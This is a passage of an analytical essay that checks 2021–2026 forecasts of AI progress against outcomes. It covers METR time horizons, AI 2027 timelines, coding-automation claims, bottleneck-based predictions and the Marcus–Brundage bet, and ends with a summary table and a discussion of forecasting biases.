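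The time horizon seemed to be on schedule in early 2026, when METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the writers' 2025 model. (The pace was 0.66 times that of a chart they had published with the forecast, but the chart contained an error.) But the path curves upwards, reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Malo and colleagues give an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the best model in METR's series, released in April. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 16 hours by the end of December, nearly three doublings short of the path. A forecast that assumes accelerating growth can therefore fit the data well for months and then miss by a wide margin.

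OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the forecast of $18 billion, and the survey respondents underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. AI Futures Project had overestimated how much AI was speeding up research. It explains in a reply to a reader that METR's trial, in which AI slowed developers down, had not yet come out when the group made its estimate. Its revised estimate of the speedup in late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

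They graded most of their descriptive predictions as on pace, which is weaker evidence because they were judging their own work and some predictions were easy. One easy prediction was that AI companies would train models on written rules of behaviour, which companies were already doing when the scenario came out. They also recorded a clear miss, having expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals and found a lead of zero to two months.

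### Moving the date back and forth

The same group has changed its forecasts considerably. Its timelines lengthened over the year to early 2026, when Lifland's median for full coding automation was in the early 2030s. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

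Part of this change came from data, since Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. But he also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles steadily every four months, that judgment alone brings the date forward by six months.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They began to use two other measures, revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers. For the second, they extrapolate the speed-up factor minus one, so an increase from 1.5 to 2 times as fast counts as one doubling.

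METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. They estimate that this speed-up came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

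The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median had been around 2030. The group's simple extrapolations give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and its full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

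These dates agree, but they are less independent than they seem, because several of them start from METR's estimate, which is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration between 1.3 and 3. If it were 1.3 and AI caused 80% of the gain, the AI speed-up would be only 1.24, and the August model might not have been far wrong. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in computing power, so other inputs may still have contributed.

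A superhuman researcher would also need good research judgment, and in its November tests METR found AI weaker at this than at coding. Infobae reports that people at Anthropic told METR that research there still advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous AI contributions. thezvi expects rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which seems easier to defend than the group's forecast.

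### Forecasts about programmers' work

The six months Amodei gave for AI to be writing 90% of code ended in September 2025. Redwood Research estimated that AI was then writing only about half of the merged code at Anthropic, so he was too early if he meant Anthropic's code. He was also too early if he meant code in general. Malo and colleagues found 16.5 million public commits (recorded code changes) on GitHub credited to an AI tool in September 2026, 19.8 times as many as in September 2025 (about 830,000). Crediting an AI is optional and how often people do it changes, so the count can't give AI's share of all code, but growth on that scale is hard to reconcile with AI having written nearly all code a year earlier.

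He said at Davos that models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of an engineer's work, a period that ends in January 2027. In October, OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. One company's record isn't conclusive for the whole profession, but it makes the forecast unlikely to come true by January.

The creator of Claude Code said in February that the title of software engineer could be gone by the end of 2026, but it is still in use. Malo and colleagues report that US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August, close to their peak of 664,300 in 2022, and that job postings for software developers have risen 16% since January 2025. These numbers don't rule out effects on particular groups, such as beginners, but they show that a forecast about who writes the code is a poor guide to how many engineers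 companies employ.

### Forecasts that named a bottleneck

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his forecast in the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* on both a trend and bottlenecks. He compared GPT-4 to a clever employee who had arrived five minutes ago and hadn't read any of the company's documents. Very long context would let a model absorb them, and he expected this, together with longer reasoning and the ability to use a computer, to lead to a "drop-in remote worker" by 2027. According to *situational awareness a two year scorecard*, the essay also gave 2027 as its date for general AI, which it called "strikingly plausible".

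Both forecasts are still open. Models now reason at length and use computers, but leading context windows stopped growing at about a million tokens, so Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true without the very long context he emphasised. According to the scorecard, experts' median forecasts for the arrival of general AI have also moved from roughly 2060 to 2033 in six years. This shows that other forecasters have moved closer to his view, but it doesn't show that he was right.

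The start-up Magic based its forecast more exclusively on context length. In August 2024 it announced a model with a 100-million-token context window, enough for about ten million lines of code, and argued that having all of a company's code and documentation in context would greatly improve AI programming. It gave no date for this improvement. At the end of 2026, leading developers' models still had windows about 1% of that size, but Anthropic's agents had ported all of Bun by dividing the code into files.

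Low ARC scores have led to both good and bad predictions. In December 2024 ARC Prize expected that OpenAI's o3, which had just done well on ARC-AGI-1, might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. It was right, since leading models scored about 3% the following May. Second Thoughts used the test in 2025 as an example of skills that may improve more slowly than coding, and expected AI to struggle outside software even if it could do month-long programming tasks by 2030. That forecast is still open, but the test turned out to be a poor example, because the best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% in July 2026. Low scores were a much better guide to the models available at the time than to models a year later.

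Patel and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, both named learning from experience as an ability AI lacks. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, and that by 2032 it could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to fix AI agents' shortcomings, including that they don't remember what people tell them. None of the three dates has arrived yet.

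*METR Time Horizons* gave a much earlier date for a different bottleneck. It predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The argument is sound in principle, because developers can increase a small part of their budget much faster than the whole. But in November METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold growth a year. The slowdown did not appear in 2026, though it could still come in 2027.

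### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

At the end of 2024 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include understanding a new film, writing a Pulitzer-quality book, mastering an unfamiliar video game and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

One task is to reliably write bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines, from a description in ordinary language or by working with a non-expert, without just gluing together existing libraries. Length is no longer the difficulty. Malo and colleagues describe the Craft suite, 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop and Word, which grew to 2.6 million lines in 12 days of public work by contributors and agents. But in the project's own roadmaps, the applications' median rating is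 50% ready for real work. On Vibe Code Bench, where models build web applications from short descriptions, selected recent models scored between 86% and 92%. Those scores are the average share of functions that worked, so they don't show how many applications were bug-free.

"Bug-free" is also a standard that human programmers rarely meet in code of that length, and judges can't confirm it by running tests. Brundage could lose this item even if agents wrote better code than most professionals. The Lean proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest progress on two of the other tasks, but the bet remains open.

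In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus made a more easily checked forecast in May 2026. He expected Claude Mythos Preview to complete less than 20%, and perhaps less than 10%, of the jobs in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online work. The essay also compares forecasts of endless doubling to expecting a baby to keep doubling in weight until it leaves for college. Growth will certainly slow at some point, as all exponential growth does, but the comparison gives no date, so it doesn't help to decide whether the slowdown will come in 2027 or 2040.

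### The forecasts together

| Forecast | Claim | Relied on | Outcome by December 2026 | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters, August 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | Gradual gains | Too low: 50.3% | Failed, because methods changed |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Drop-in remote worker by 2027 | Compute trend, long context and other fixes | Open | Reasoning and computer use arrived; windows stopped growing |
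| Magic, August 2024 | 100-million-token context will transform coding | Context bottleneck | No date to score | Agents did large projects with smaller windows |
| ARC Prize, December 2024 | o3 may score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2 | Unseen problems | Correct: about 3% | Held for o3, but not for models a year later |
| Marcus and Brundage, December 2024 | Brundage: 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027 | Marcus: lack of reliability and understanding | Open | Unsettled |
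| METR, March 2025 | Month-long software tasks within five years | Seven-month doubling | Open, ahead of schedule | Exponential growth held; the rate was too slow |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Coding trend | Too early on most readings | Adoption was slower |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Benchmark trend | Too high: 74.5% | Failed, partly because of faulty tasks |
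| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | 80% horizon of about three weeks by the end of 2026 | Accelerating growth | Probably too high | No sign of the required acceleration |
| Patel, June 2025 | Taxes by 2028, human-like learning on the job by 2032 | Continual learning | Open | Notes are a partial substitute |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade to fix agents | Memory and other shortcomings | Open | Unsettled |
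| Cotra, January 2026 | Median horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026 | Mostly the long-run rate | Too low: about 40 hours by September | The rate was too slow |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at the end of 2026 | Recent rate and Opus 4.6 | Open, perhaps slightly too high | Recent rate roughly held |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Most or all engineering work in 6 to 12 months | Coding trend | Open until January, unlikely | Coding improved faster than the rest of the job |
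| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | Slower growth in 2026 or 2027 | Limits on reinforcement learning | No slowdown seen in 2026 | Open for 2027 |
| Kokotajlo's model, August 2026 | Under 4% chance of a 1.7-fold AI speed-up by November | Model of AI progress | Happened, if METR's estimate is right | Gains from AI came sooner |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Acceleration at Anthropic | Open | Depends on judgment improving too |

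The table can't show whether trends or bottlenecks give better forecasts. Most of the trend forecasts have a number and a near date, so they can be clearly proved wrong. Among the forecasts that mainly rely on a bottleneck, only ARC Prize's has a clear result, and it concerned a single model. The others are still open or have no date. Bottleneck forecasters have therefore avoided many misses, but they have given little evidence that they can predict when a limit will end.

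### Benchmarks and real work

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated progress on benchmarks. Forecasts for MATH and METR's time horizons were too low, as was Cotra's January median. Among the forecasts that were too high, those for SWE-bench did not account for faulty tasks, *AI 2027* assumed accelerating growth, and Epoch's estimate for context windows extrapolated a burst of growth that had already ended.

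Forecasts about real work were more often too optimistic, as with Amodei's 90% and the predicted end of the job title. Naam estimates that *AI 2027* overstates by more than a hundredfold the length of real research tasks that AI can do. But revenue grew faster than expected, and the speed-up at Anthropic, if METR measured it correctly, also surprised people who follow the field closely. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

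So the contrast between forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of real work is a tendency with large exceptions. It may partly reflect who made the forecasts. The boldest claims about programmers came from people at Anthropic, which sells coding agents, while independent forecasters made most of the benchmark predictions. To separate the effect of who is forecasting from the effect of what they forecast, the same people would have to forecast both a benchmark and a measure of real work for the same date.

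### How the bottlenecks gave way

Models got past the limit on context length mostly through workarounds such as search, notes and separate agents, although they also got better at finding passages in long inputs. Both better models and workarounds also improved performance at learning a new game. Astra did far better than earlier models in the same plain harness, and better still with memory features.

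Accumulating errors are the clearest example of a model weakness that can be worked around. Models without tools still fail at long chains of exact steps, much as LeCun argued in 2023, but an agent can have a program carry out the steps. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to such symbolic tools and sees it as support for his long-held view that language models need them. He may be right about the models, but a forecast about software has to cover the whole agent, and a weakness that a tool can compensate for won't delay the agent's progress.

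So far, notes are the only workaround for AI models' difficulty in learning from experience, and they are a weak one. This bottleneck has lasted longer than many others, which is some reason to take Patel's and Karpathy's forecast dates seriously.

### Which forecasts people remember

These forecasts are a biased sample. People remember bold predictions, especially those by well-known figures, and bring them up again when they clearly come true or clearly fail. Cautious forecasts that turn out roughly right get little attention. If 200 people each made a prediction with a 5% chance of coming true by luck, about ten would be right, and those ten would be the ones people quote.

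METR's and Cotra's forecasts and much of *AI 2027* depend on the same time-horizon data, so their errors aren't independent evidence of how well people forecast. Forecasters' own accounts may add another bias, because they choose which predictions to revisit in public. A fairer test would collect every forecast made on a platform in a given month, with its probability, and score them all when they fall due.
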